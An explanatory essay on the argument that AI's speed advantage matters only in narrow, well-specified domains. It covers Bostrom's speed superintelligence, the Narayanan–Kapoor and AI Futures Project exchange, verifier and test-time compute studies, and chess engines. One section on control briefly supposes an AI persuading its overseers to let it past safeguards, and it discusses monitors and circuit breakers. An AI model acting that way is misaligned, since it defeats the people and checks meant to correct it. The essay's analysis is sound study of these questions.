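# The claim that AI's speed advantage matters only in narrow, well-specified domains

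## What the reply claims and where it comes from

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machine speed is decisive in chess and a few similar tasks but irrelevant in most others. They also argue that skilled people already forecast and persuade about as well as anyone or anything could. Both claims are part of the normal-technology view, which holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will arrive over decades and which people can keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with a long-standing argument by writers on AI risk. Those writers start from the fact that computers do some kinds of mental work far faster than people, and conclude that a machine that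 thought as well as a person, but thousands of times faster, would outdo people at almost everything.

### The argument from speed

The argument's usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes several ways a mind could surpass ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definition of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence gets its power from many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

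Speed is perhaps the easiest of these to believe in, because the difference in hardware is already so large. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A mind that exploited this would find the outside world very slow, and Bostrom suggested it might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual environment.

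A speed advantage in this sense means doing the same mental work in less time, which is easy to confuse with having more workers. In the reading-group summary's example, someone who searches the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Extra workers help when a job splits into parts, but they lose some of the gain to talking with each other. Some recent projections concern the number of workers rather than their speed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that if hardware, spending and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, the computing power effectively available will grow about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. That would be enough to run, for each AI system running today, more copies than there are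 people alive, though none of the copies would need to think faster than the original.

Bostrom allowed that each form of superintelligence suits some tasks better than others, but he thought that each could eventually produce the rest. A mind with nothing but speed, for example, could spend its extra time designing a smarter one. A more recent version of the argument appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. If so, speed alone might be enough, provided that it is the sort of superiority that wins contests in the real world.

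### The reply, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument about speed by asking what AI should be compared with. They think "intelligence" is the wrong quantity to compare, because nobody can define it well enough to rank species along a single line. They think what matters for the effects of AI is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors, with almost the same bodies and brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. Since AI is another tool, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the fair comparison is with a tool-augmented human, meaning a person or team working with software, including AI, under the person's direction. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than a human with those tools.

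Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence differently, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The two standards are closer than they look, since any large organisation uses a great deal of software, but Narayanan and Kapoor's is stricter because it also lets the humans use AI.

They then concede that speed is a real human limitation and that it explains why machines beat people so badly at chess, the best case for the speed argument. Even a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests. Defeat for a tool-augmented human would look like this, with the person having nothing left to contribute. Beating an unaided person does not show that a machine has reached that point.

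The reply depends mostly on its next claim. Narayanan and Kapoor write that human speed limits are "irrelevant in most areas" because most areas demand neither rapid sequential calculation nor very quick reactions. A few tasks do demand superhuman speed, and their example is the control of nuclear reactors. There, engineers make up for human slowness by building narrow automated tools for the fast parts, while people keep control of the whole system.

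This argument takes up a few sentences in a long essay whose stated aim is to set out a worldview, not to defend a proposition. The essay offers no survey of occupations to support "most", and the reactor is its only example for the claim about engineered solutions. It also treats speed as something a task either requires or does not, which leaves out tasks where speed is useful but not required. A lawyer doesn't need superhuman speed to write a brief, but one who could write and check twenty drafts before the deadline would often file a better brief than one with time for two. How long extra attempts keep improving the result varies from task to task, and showing that a task doesn't strictly require speed does not settle it.

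### The two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predict from this picture of human ability that relatively few real-world mental tasks resemble chess, where AI can "blow past human performance". In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", the error that even the best possible predictor would make because the outcome is partly random. They believe human performance is already close to that limit. The ceiling, the best result anyone could achieve given what can be known and done, would then be only slightly above what good practitioners manage today.

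They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They think this holds "particularly" for teams, and "especially" for people with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The prediction sets no threshold for "meaningfully", so a small, steady lead for AI would be compatible with it. "Trained" means that a victory over the general public would not count. "Geopolitical", on its face, excludes sport and share prices. The condition about self-interest responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of existing persuasion tests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study they discuss, some subjects only reported whether they believed a claim after talking with an AI, and others could at most give up a £20 bonus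 to charity. People donate to charity of their own accord, so such results are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also unsure how much allowance to make for human weaknesses that they regard as well known and minor. They name poor calibration in forecasting, where a person's stated probabilities don't match how often things happen, and limited patience in persuasion. This uncertainty leaves their predictions looser than they first appear. If an AI beat expert teams only because its probabilities were better calibrated, or changed minds only because it never tired of the conversation, a critic would say the AI had won, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say the result fell within their allowance. They have set no figure that would settle the disagreement.

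### Kinds of limit, and claims that come apart

Speed can fail to help for more than one reason. In slides presented at a World Bank conference under the same title as the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorted the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and knowledge limits (as in medical research). The slide contains little more than these labels and the thesis that "most tasks aren't like chess", but the reasoning is presumably as follows. A chess player who could calculate more would play better. A very good writer would gain little from more calculation, because very good writing can't be improved much or because people don't agree on what would improve it. Medical research is limited by a lack of facts, and facts about treatments come from trials on patients. The essay similarly argues that new knowledge about people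 often requires experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy, and that societies will not let anyone scale up those experiments at will.

A knowledge limit differs from a low ceiling. Fast thinking is of little use to the writer because there is little left to gain. The best achievable medical treatment may improve a great deal once a trial's results are in, but fast thinking is of limited use to the researcher because it does not speed up the trial, which is the bottleneck.

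The short form of the reply, that AI's speed matters only in narrow, well-specified domains, packs together three claims that deserve separate treatment.

- The speed claim: thinking faster than people rarely matters. Narayanan and Kapoor state this outright.
- The ceiling claim: in many areas skilled people are already near the best achievable result. They state this too, as something they "think", and name forecasting and persuasion.
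- The feedback claim: the exceptions are tasks with crisp goals and quick feedback. This one is a reconstruction.

The essay does contain material that could support the feedback claim. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess within hours from little more than the rules, with self-driving cars, which went through a similar loop of trial and improvement but needed over two decades because mistakes on the road can do serious harm. They also argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble real professional work. But the first argument is about how quickly developers can build a good system, and the second is about how to test one. Neither amounts to the claim that a fast system gains nothing where goals are vague and feedback is slow. The feedback claim is a plausible extension, and it would add a rule for spotting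 the exceptions in advance, which the essay lacks, but refuting it would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The same goes for strategy, which others have added to the list of areas with low ceilings. Narayanan and Kapoor do not name it, and they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

Either the speed claim or the ceiling claim can also be false while the other is true. Speed might be useless even if ceilings are high, because a slower but better mind would win. It might also be quite useful when ceilings are low, as Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the summer of 2026. An AI forecaster no more accurate than the best people would let anyone ask a question that nobody would hire a human team to answer, and get the answer in minutes instead of weeks.

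### The exchange with the AI Futures Project

The most direct answer to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's members expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within about two to ten years. They agree that some domains have an irreducible error, but see no reason to place the limit at the human level. They deny that there is such a level, because the most talented person in a city of a million will usually surpass the most talented person in a village of a hundred, and people have often mistaken the current champion for the limit of what is possible.

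The AI Futures Project supports this with a short history of forecasting. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting with formal statistics, and he later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus worked out how to weight a crowd's predictions so that the crowd beat its individual members. The AI Futures Project argues that somebody writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasting could get, and that somebody writing in 2010 would have thought the same of individual superforecasters. It adds that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if people had reached the maximum. To the objection that intelligence has no single scale, it replies that size has none either (a snake can be forty feet long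 and six inches wide), yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

The history is good evidence that estimates of a ceiling tend to be proved wrong, but weaker evidence that AI will beat a well-equipped team. The advances came largely from better selection of forecasters, better pooling of their views and better software, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor count as part of the human side. A reader who commented under the post pointed out a related weakness. Athletes and ships have also kept improving, but by shrinking steps, which is consistent with a ceiling. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, where the room for improvement may be small, and allows in a footnote that the limit could lie exactly where people are now.

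They also argue that even if nothing can be smarter than the brightest humans, people would face minds of that ability running many times faster and available in any quantity. This argument adds copying to Bostrom's idea of speed superintelligence.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They complained that what they called Alexander's response mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer it point by point, but they did reply on forecasting. They say the argument from evolution does not apply to their position, because they had already rejected the idea that biology fixes what people can do. They also say the irreducible error can change over time. Better polls lead to better election forecasts, and so does better training, some of which may come from research done with AI.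 Progress in AI can therefore improve both human and AI forecasting. They argue that forecasting is unlike chess, where large amounts of computation give a machine a decisive speed advantage. In their view, the computations involved in forecasting are simple enough that trained teams with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as well as is possible.

This is their clearest account of why speed should not matter in forecasting. It ties the speed claim to the ceiling claim by arguing that extra computation can't improve a forecast already at the ceiling. They assert this about the structure of the problem without deriving or measuring it. The concession about a moving limit also creates a problem. If the human team may use any tool, including the best AI forecaster, the AI can win only where the team makes the AI's advice worse. An AI could plainly defeat the original version of the claim,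 which refers to simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general answer to the worry about self-improving AI. They argue that many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so no improvement in design can remove them. The same reasoning would apply to a large population of fast minds waiting on a drug trial or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

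The two camps disagree less about the near future. Their joint statement of November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), treats AI as mostly a normal, tool-like technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. Alexander has since moved closer to his opponents on method. In the 2026 post he calls forecasting "a great test case" and says he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction. He writes that if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term.

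AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a newsletter post from July 2026, disputes that inference, though it agrees that forecasting has a low ceiling. It compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at them over the next couple of years. But it argues that forecasting is the exception, and that chess, mathematics and programming are early signs of what will happen nearly everywhere else. It likens being reassured by a draw in forecasting to being reassured that AI cannot beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. The objection seems logically sound, because a tie in a domain that leaves little room for skill is weak evidence about domains that leave more. The forecasting prediction could come true even if the general claim is false.

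### Why the claim matters for control

The normal-technology view of the economy does not depend on this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic effects to come slowly because habits, organisations and laws change slowly, however capable AI becomes. Their view of safety depends on the claim much more. They describe the feared disaster as a chain in which AI systems gain power as they become more capable, until humans lose control. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the system's goals match human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather concentrate on preventing the system from gaining power.

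That job is far easier if no AI greatly outclasses people who have AI to help them. Familiar engineering methods may then be enough: audits before release, monitoring during use, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and access only to the data and tools that a task needs. Persuasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor single out, matters because people run these safeguards, and an AI that could persuade them to act against their own interests could also persuade them to let it past the safeguards. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI stays close to human level, but doubts that AI will stay there. It compares relying on these controls after that to using ordinary computer security against a national intelligence agency.

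Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a human should approve every action an AI takes, because the reviewer either starts approving actions without really checking them or loses out to a competitor who skips the review. Part of the reason must be that people cannot check work as fast as machines produce it. They favour an approach like the reactor's, in which automated monitors, including simpler and more reliable AI systems that watch more capable ones, do the fast checking and people step in when something looks wrong. So even on their account, a speed advantage matters for control. They are betting that engineers can compensate for it, but these monitors work only as well as their designers can specify what to look for.

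## How thinking faster can produce better results, and what limits it

Faster thinking can finish a job sooner. It can also improve the result by leaving time for more attempts or for gathering more evidence before a judgement. Each of these gains has a limit that depends on the task. A few simple formulas describe the main cases.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a job, that a machine does this thinking s times faster than a person, and that everything else takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) + p/s days, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

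1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With s = 100, a job that is 90% thinking speeds up about 9.2 times, one that is 50% thinking about 2 times, and one that is 30% thinking about 1.4 times. Even if thinking took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10, 2 and about 1.4 for the same jobs. The ten-million-fold gap between digital components and neurons would therefore at most double the speed of a job that is half waiting.

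Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument about science and the economy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gets nothing from another pilot. Amodei adapted the term and proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He imagined an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and listed what he guessed would hold it back.

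Amodei's first limit on what AI can achieve is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. A shortage of data can also make extra intelligence useless. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. The last two limits are human constraints, such as clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei's essay doesn't isolate the value of speed, because the system he imagines also reasons better than people and runs as many copies. But the slow outside world and the human constraints play the same role in his argument as (1 − p) in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that isn't sped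 up.

The standard objection to this kind of calculation is that p isn't fixed, because people reorganise work around whatever has become faster. In a project with 50 hours of thinking and 50 hours of experiments, thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 50.5. But at that speed, the team could do ten times as much thinking in 5 hours. If the extra planning made half of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 30 hours, a speed-up of 3.3 times instead of 2.

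Amodei expects something like this to happen on a large scale. He thinks the other factors will limit intelligence heavily at first, but that it will increasingly find ways around them, for example through laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. Part of his evidence is that important discoveries in biology often came years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a lack of ideas delayed such discoveries, and guesses that having many more talented researchers could increase their rate at least tenfold. The CRISPR case shows that an idea can arrive late, but not how many other discoveries were delayed because they needed an experiment, and the tenfold figure is a guess by the head of a company that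 sells AI.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology essay, offers an example from *AI 2027* that depends less on brilliance. Many AI systems working as researchers watch training experiments closely and stop the poor ones early, which frees computing power for the promising ones. They could do this without being cleverer than human researchers, because it would only require constant attention, which is expensive when people provide it.

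Reorganisation can also make the slow part longer. A team that produces ten times as many proposals has ten times as many to review, and if people do the reviewing, it may take up all the time saved. Amdahl's law is thus a fair guide to the effect of adding a fast machine to an existing process, but a poor one once people have rebuilt the process around the machine.

### Repeated attempts

The time saved can also go into trying again. Say each attempt at a task succeeds with chance q, independently of the others, and a verifier checks every attempt. A verifier is a test, rule or judge that tells a good result from a bad one, and a perfect verifier never gets it wrong. With a perfect verifier, n attempts produce a success, and somebody can pick it out, with chance

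1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.02 and n = 200 this is about 98%, so a system that fails 49 times out of 50 becomes nearly reliable. Without a verifier, the same 200 attempts produce about four good answers mixed in with 196 bad ones, and choosing one at random succeeds 2% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Taking the most common answer sometimes helps, but only if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one, and essays or business plans never match closely enough to be counted as the same answer.

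This is the strongest reason to expect well-specified tasks, whose goals people can state in advance and whose results they can check easily, to be special. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a fast machine can safely submit thousands of attempts. Nobody has a comparable test for a merger or a peace offer, and people often learn only years later whether it worked. This feedback delay (the time between an action and learning whether it worked) limits the number of attempts however fast the thinking is. If each result takes a month, a year allows twelve attempts one after another. At q = 0.02, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 22%.

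The formula also overestimates how much repetition helps, because it assumes every problem is equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small language model's attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt, so the formula predicts a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With far more attempts, it produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems. But choosing its most common answer gave the right result for only about 43% of the problems, so voting often failed to select a correct answer the model had produced.

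Most real verifiers fall between perfect and useless. If a test accepts a correct answer with chance t and a wrong one with chance f, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

Iyengar proves that when somebody picks at random among the accepted answers, further attempts push the success rate towards the share of accepted answers that are correct, but never past it. Suppose again that q = 0.02, and that the test passes every correct answer. If it also passes one wrong answer in twenty, success levels off at about 29%. If it passes only one wrong answer in a hundred, the limit rises to 67%, and at one in a thousand it reaches 95%. Even the least accurate of these tests raises success from 2% to 29%. But the rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the test has to be, so the hardest problems, where a fast machine would most need to rely on repetition,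 also need the best tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a worse problem in programming. They let models attempt short exercises until a program passed the ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of hidden tests. Some of the programs failed. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the ordinary tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. When the researchers counted the harm of a faulty program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing were free. Models solve the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, where a program that passes the ordinary tests is more likely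 to be wrong.

This result is limited because the exercises were short, the models now look weak, and the researchers chose the penalty. For some models, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. Still, the study supports the feedback claim better than anything in the normal-technology essay does, which two of the study's three authors wrote.

Better models don't solve the problem. Iyengar compared 17 models on one set of programming exercises, and the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A weak model's passing programs are still more likely to be wrong, because it writes so few correct ones, but a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch. With verifiers that give scores instead of a pass or fail, raising the pass mark for the stronger model removed the difference.

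Repeated checks help only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one changed the success rate on those problems by at most 0.3 points, though it raised the rate on a set of hard science questions by as much as 4.8 points. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, using five verdicts per comparison instead of one lowered success from 57.1% to 53.4%, while the verifier produced five times as much text. The test covered only 98 tasks, so the drop may be partly chance, but the extra verdicts showed no clear benefit.

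### Irreducible error

A forecaster cannot make 200 predictions about an election and keep the correct one, because the verdict arrives only after the forecast is due. Extra thinking has to help in some other way. When somebody estimates a quantity, the expected squared error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they scatter around their own average. Noise is the randomness in the outcome itself, which no estimate can remove. For forecasts of events, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

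If many events each have a 0.8 chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and nobody with the same information can expect to do better. A second forecaster's probabilities average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bias adds 0.01 and the scatter another 0.01, for a score of 0.18. More thinking could remove that extra 0.02, since averaging many independent estimates reduces the scatter and checking against past results can reveal the bias. Neither method reduces the remaining 0.16. This arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that machine speed has little to offer in forecasting, if trained teams really have removed most of their bias and scatter.

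But 0.16 is the best possible average score only if the forecaster knows nothing more than that each event has a 0.8 chance. Suppose more evidence divides the events evenly into those with a 0.95 chance and those with a 0.65 chance. The best possible scores for the two groups are 0.0475 and 0.2275, which average about 0.138 for the same events. A forecaster's irreducible error therefore depends on what the forecaster knows, and working faster can let the forecaster learn more. A machine that reads a thousand local news reports in the time a person needs for ten may find the evidence that separates the two groups.

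The evidence has to be good, though, because the improvement equals the square of the distance it moves the probabilities, here 0.15² = 0.0225. Evidence that moved them by only 0.05 either way would improve the score by 0.0025, which would take a very large number of questions to notice. Some information is also unavailable at any speed, because nobody recorded it or because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. The shortage of data and the chaotic systems that Amodei describes are limits of this kind. He thinks even a superintelligence might do little more for particle physics than help build the next accelerator sooner. Since Narayanan and Kapoor grant that new information can move the limit, the dispute is over how much useful evidence good human teams leave unread, which arithmetic can't settle.

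### Extra computation at answer time

Researchers can measure fairly directly how much extra thinking helps by letting the same AI model do more computing before it answers. They call this computing test-time or inference compute. These experiments show which kinds of task benefit from more thought. They don't test whether AI outperforms people with tools, because they compare a model only with itself using less compute.

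The widest comparison comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, which amounts to being given a perfect verifier. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

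Larger budgets raised scores substantially in hacking, advanced mathematics, expert-level questions and command-line tasks. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark in the main experiment. Knowing whether an answer was right mattered most for the expert-level questions and one of the software benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones, so a plateau in one model's scores may not be the highest score possible on the task. However, all of these tasks have answers that can be graded, and few real clients would tolerate 999 submissions.

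The value of a verifier is clearer in web search, where a good answer is often hard to find but easy to check. In *FineVerify* (2026), an AI system broke each question into small parts and checked every candidate answer against evidence for each part. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, and was still rising, but it stayed nearly flat when a simple vote chose the answer. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), going from 8 attempts to 32 without a verifier raised accuracy only from about 10% to 15.2% and took some 370 more uses of search tools.

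A verifier can also be built by combining many unreliable ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines their scores. Weaver's results kept improving up to roughly a hundred times the computing per question at which voting levelled off. But a combined score that works in one field may fail in another. When Iyengar submitted the answer Weaver scored highest for each question, it was right for 86 to 93% of the mathematics problems but only about 43% of the hard science questions. A single verdict from an AI judge did better on the science questions, at 46 to 49%.

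Without a verifier, longer reasoning has mixed results. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5's score on a test of short factual questions stayed around 52% even when it reasoned ten times as long. This is expected if the model lacks the relevant fact, since reasoning doesn't supply facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were an exception and improved by more than 5% with more thinking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. The researchers had to design these tasks specially, because the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests.

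Predicting world events is a more useful case because the model cannot check its answer at all. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past events to test AI agents, GPT-5.5 made better forecasts when it reasoned more. The largest gain came from going from no reasoning to some, and the highest settings added little. With no reasoning, its probabilities were extremely poor, although it picked the right outcome more often than they would suggest. Much of the extra thinking went into choosing a sensible probability, which in the terms used above means reducing bias and variance. So more thinking can still improve results on a task without a verifier, up to a point. The gains may have levelled off because no one could have predicted the events much better, or only because GPT-5.5 could not. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

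### Speed, copies and quality

The formula for repeated attempts gives the same result whether one fast machine makes the attempts or many slow ones do. Two hundred copies working for an hour produce as many attempts as one copy working two hundred times as fast. Copies can therefore replace speed when attempts are independent, but not when the steps of a single attempt must follow one another.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) compared long and short attempts at mathematical proofs. Models had a fixed budget for each of 57 olympiad problems, to use on one long attempt or on up to eight short ones. The paper separates the work on a proof into finding a strategy and carrying it out. Every way of dividing the budget works equally well if each stretch of work has the same chance of finding a strategy and a short attempt always leaves enough time to carry it out.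 If short attempts don't always leave enough time, and strategies are hard to find, one long attempt does best.

To measure the second part of the work separately, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a sketch of a working strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then completed 162 of 171 proofs within the length of one short attempt, and the formula for repeated attempts predicted its results on long attempts well. Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed extra time to turn a strategy into a proof, so a longer attempt helped it in a way that starting over did not. The formula's predictions for long attempts by Opus were off by about 7 proofs out of 171, and by about 3 once the researchers allowed for that extra time.

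McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. Dividing a budget among parallel attempts worked best on medical and general-knowledge questions, which a model answers without tools, and worst on software, command-line and mathematical tasks in which the model acts on a computer and each action changes what it can do next. In much professional work, each step also affects the next, which suggests that speed helps more there than running copies that start from scratch. Copies can also cooperate, but the gain may be modest. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites a score of 91.9% on a command-line benchmark for a multi-agent system called Sol Ultra, against 88.8% for a single agent.

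Different models tend to fail on the same problems, so combining them helps less than it would if their failures were independent. When Iyengar combined two models on the competition mathematics problems, the gain was 1.6 points, compared with a predicted 5 points for independent failures.

Neither speed nor extra copies can always make up for worse reasoning. Suppose that 70% of a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, and that a stronger model gets 80% right on its first attempt. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, the weak model then cannot catch up by trying again, however many attempts it makes. If the tests were perfect, it could catch up, as long as it sometimes wrote a correct program. Bostrom suggests that a mind whose only advantage was speed could spend its extra time designing a smarter one. It too would need a reliable way to tell whether a new design was smarter,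 and it would need the answer quickly.

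## Chess and securities trading, where machine speed decides

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that machines have beaten people decisively at chess, and they attribute this to human slowness. Speed explains only part of that result. It does settle certain contests between share traders, the other familiar case of machines winning by being fast.

### What a chess engine does with its time

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by combining search with evaluation. The search tries a move, then every reply, then every answer to each reply, and so on. It can't follow most of these lines to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. The engine then works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

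*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, chose its moves. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that human experts had devised, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It used this score only in quiet positions, after playing out any captures and checks. A method called alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines that were provably worse than one it had already found.

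More time lets a chess engine search deeper, but the work grows quickly with depth. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move deeper (by either side) multiplies the work by about 30. Doubling the time therefore adds only about a fifth of a move to a search that examines everything, and about two fifths if alpha-beta pruning works as well as possible. Real engines go deeper because they also drop lines that merely look bad.

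Players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is d points ahead should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half, so a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Ratings in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind study by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), allow a rough estimate of how much doubling the time adds. The study rated two neural-network programs, Leela Chess Zero and a version of AlphaZero, first when each played its network's preferred move and again when each simulated 400 continuations before every move. The simulations added 566 points for Leela and 693 for AlphaZero. Since 400 is between eight and nine doublings, each doubling added about 65 to 80 points, which means an expected score of about 60% against the same program with half the time. The gain is probably smaller for engines that already think for a long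 time, partly because, as Silver and colleagues note, top-level chess has so many draws that rating differences shrink.

In the same ratings, an engine's strength also depends on how it uses its time. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it spent 1.5 seconds on a position as a whole than when it spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move separately, although the total time was about the same. At 65 to 80 points per doubling of thinking time, that is like having roughly eight times as long to think.

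### Whether speed is the right explanation

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess despite searching far more slowly. In the 100 games that Silver and colleagues reported, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which is a rating lead of 100 points. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, a ratio of 875. At the rate above, that speed advantage by itself should have put Stockfish more than 600 points ahead, enough to score about 97%. AlphaZero's neural network estimated who was likely to win and which moves were worth examining, so it searched far fewer and far better lines.

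Counting positions makes AlphaZero look more efficient than it was. Both programs had a minute per move, but AlphaZero ran on four chips built for neural networks and did much more computation on each position. Some chess programmers also objected that the match settings, including a small memory allowance, had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a real tournament. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

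Ruoss and colleagues went further and removed the search. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a neural network to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without looking ahead to the opponent's replies. In blitz games (a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

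Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest several reasons. People resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups of opponents may have ratings that aren't comparable, and the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs punish more severely. It also had trouble finishing games, because several winning moves could look equally good and it sometimes drifted between plans. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move once the win was nearly certain, which gave the network a little help from search. In their own tournament, it was still more than 600 points behind Stockfish given 1.5 seconds per move.

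A network from the Leela family needs even less calculation. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it plays at grandmaster level and outputs each move after a single pass through the network.

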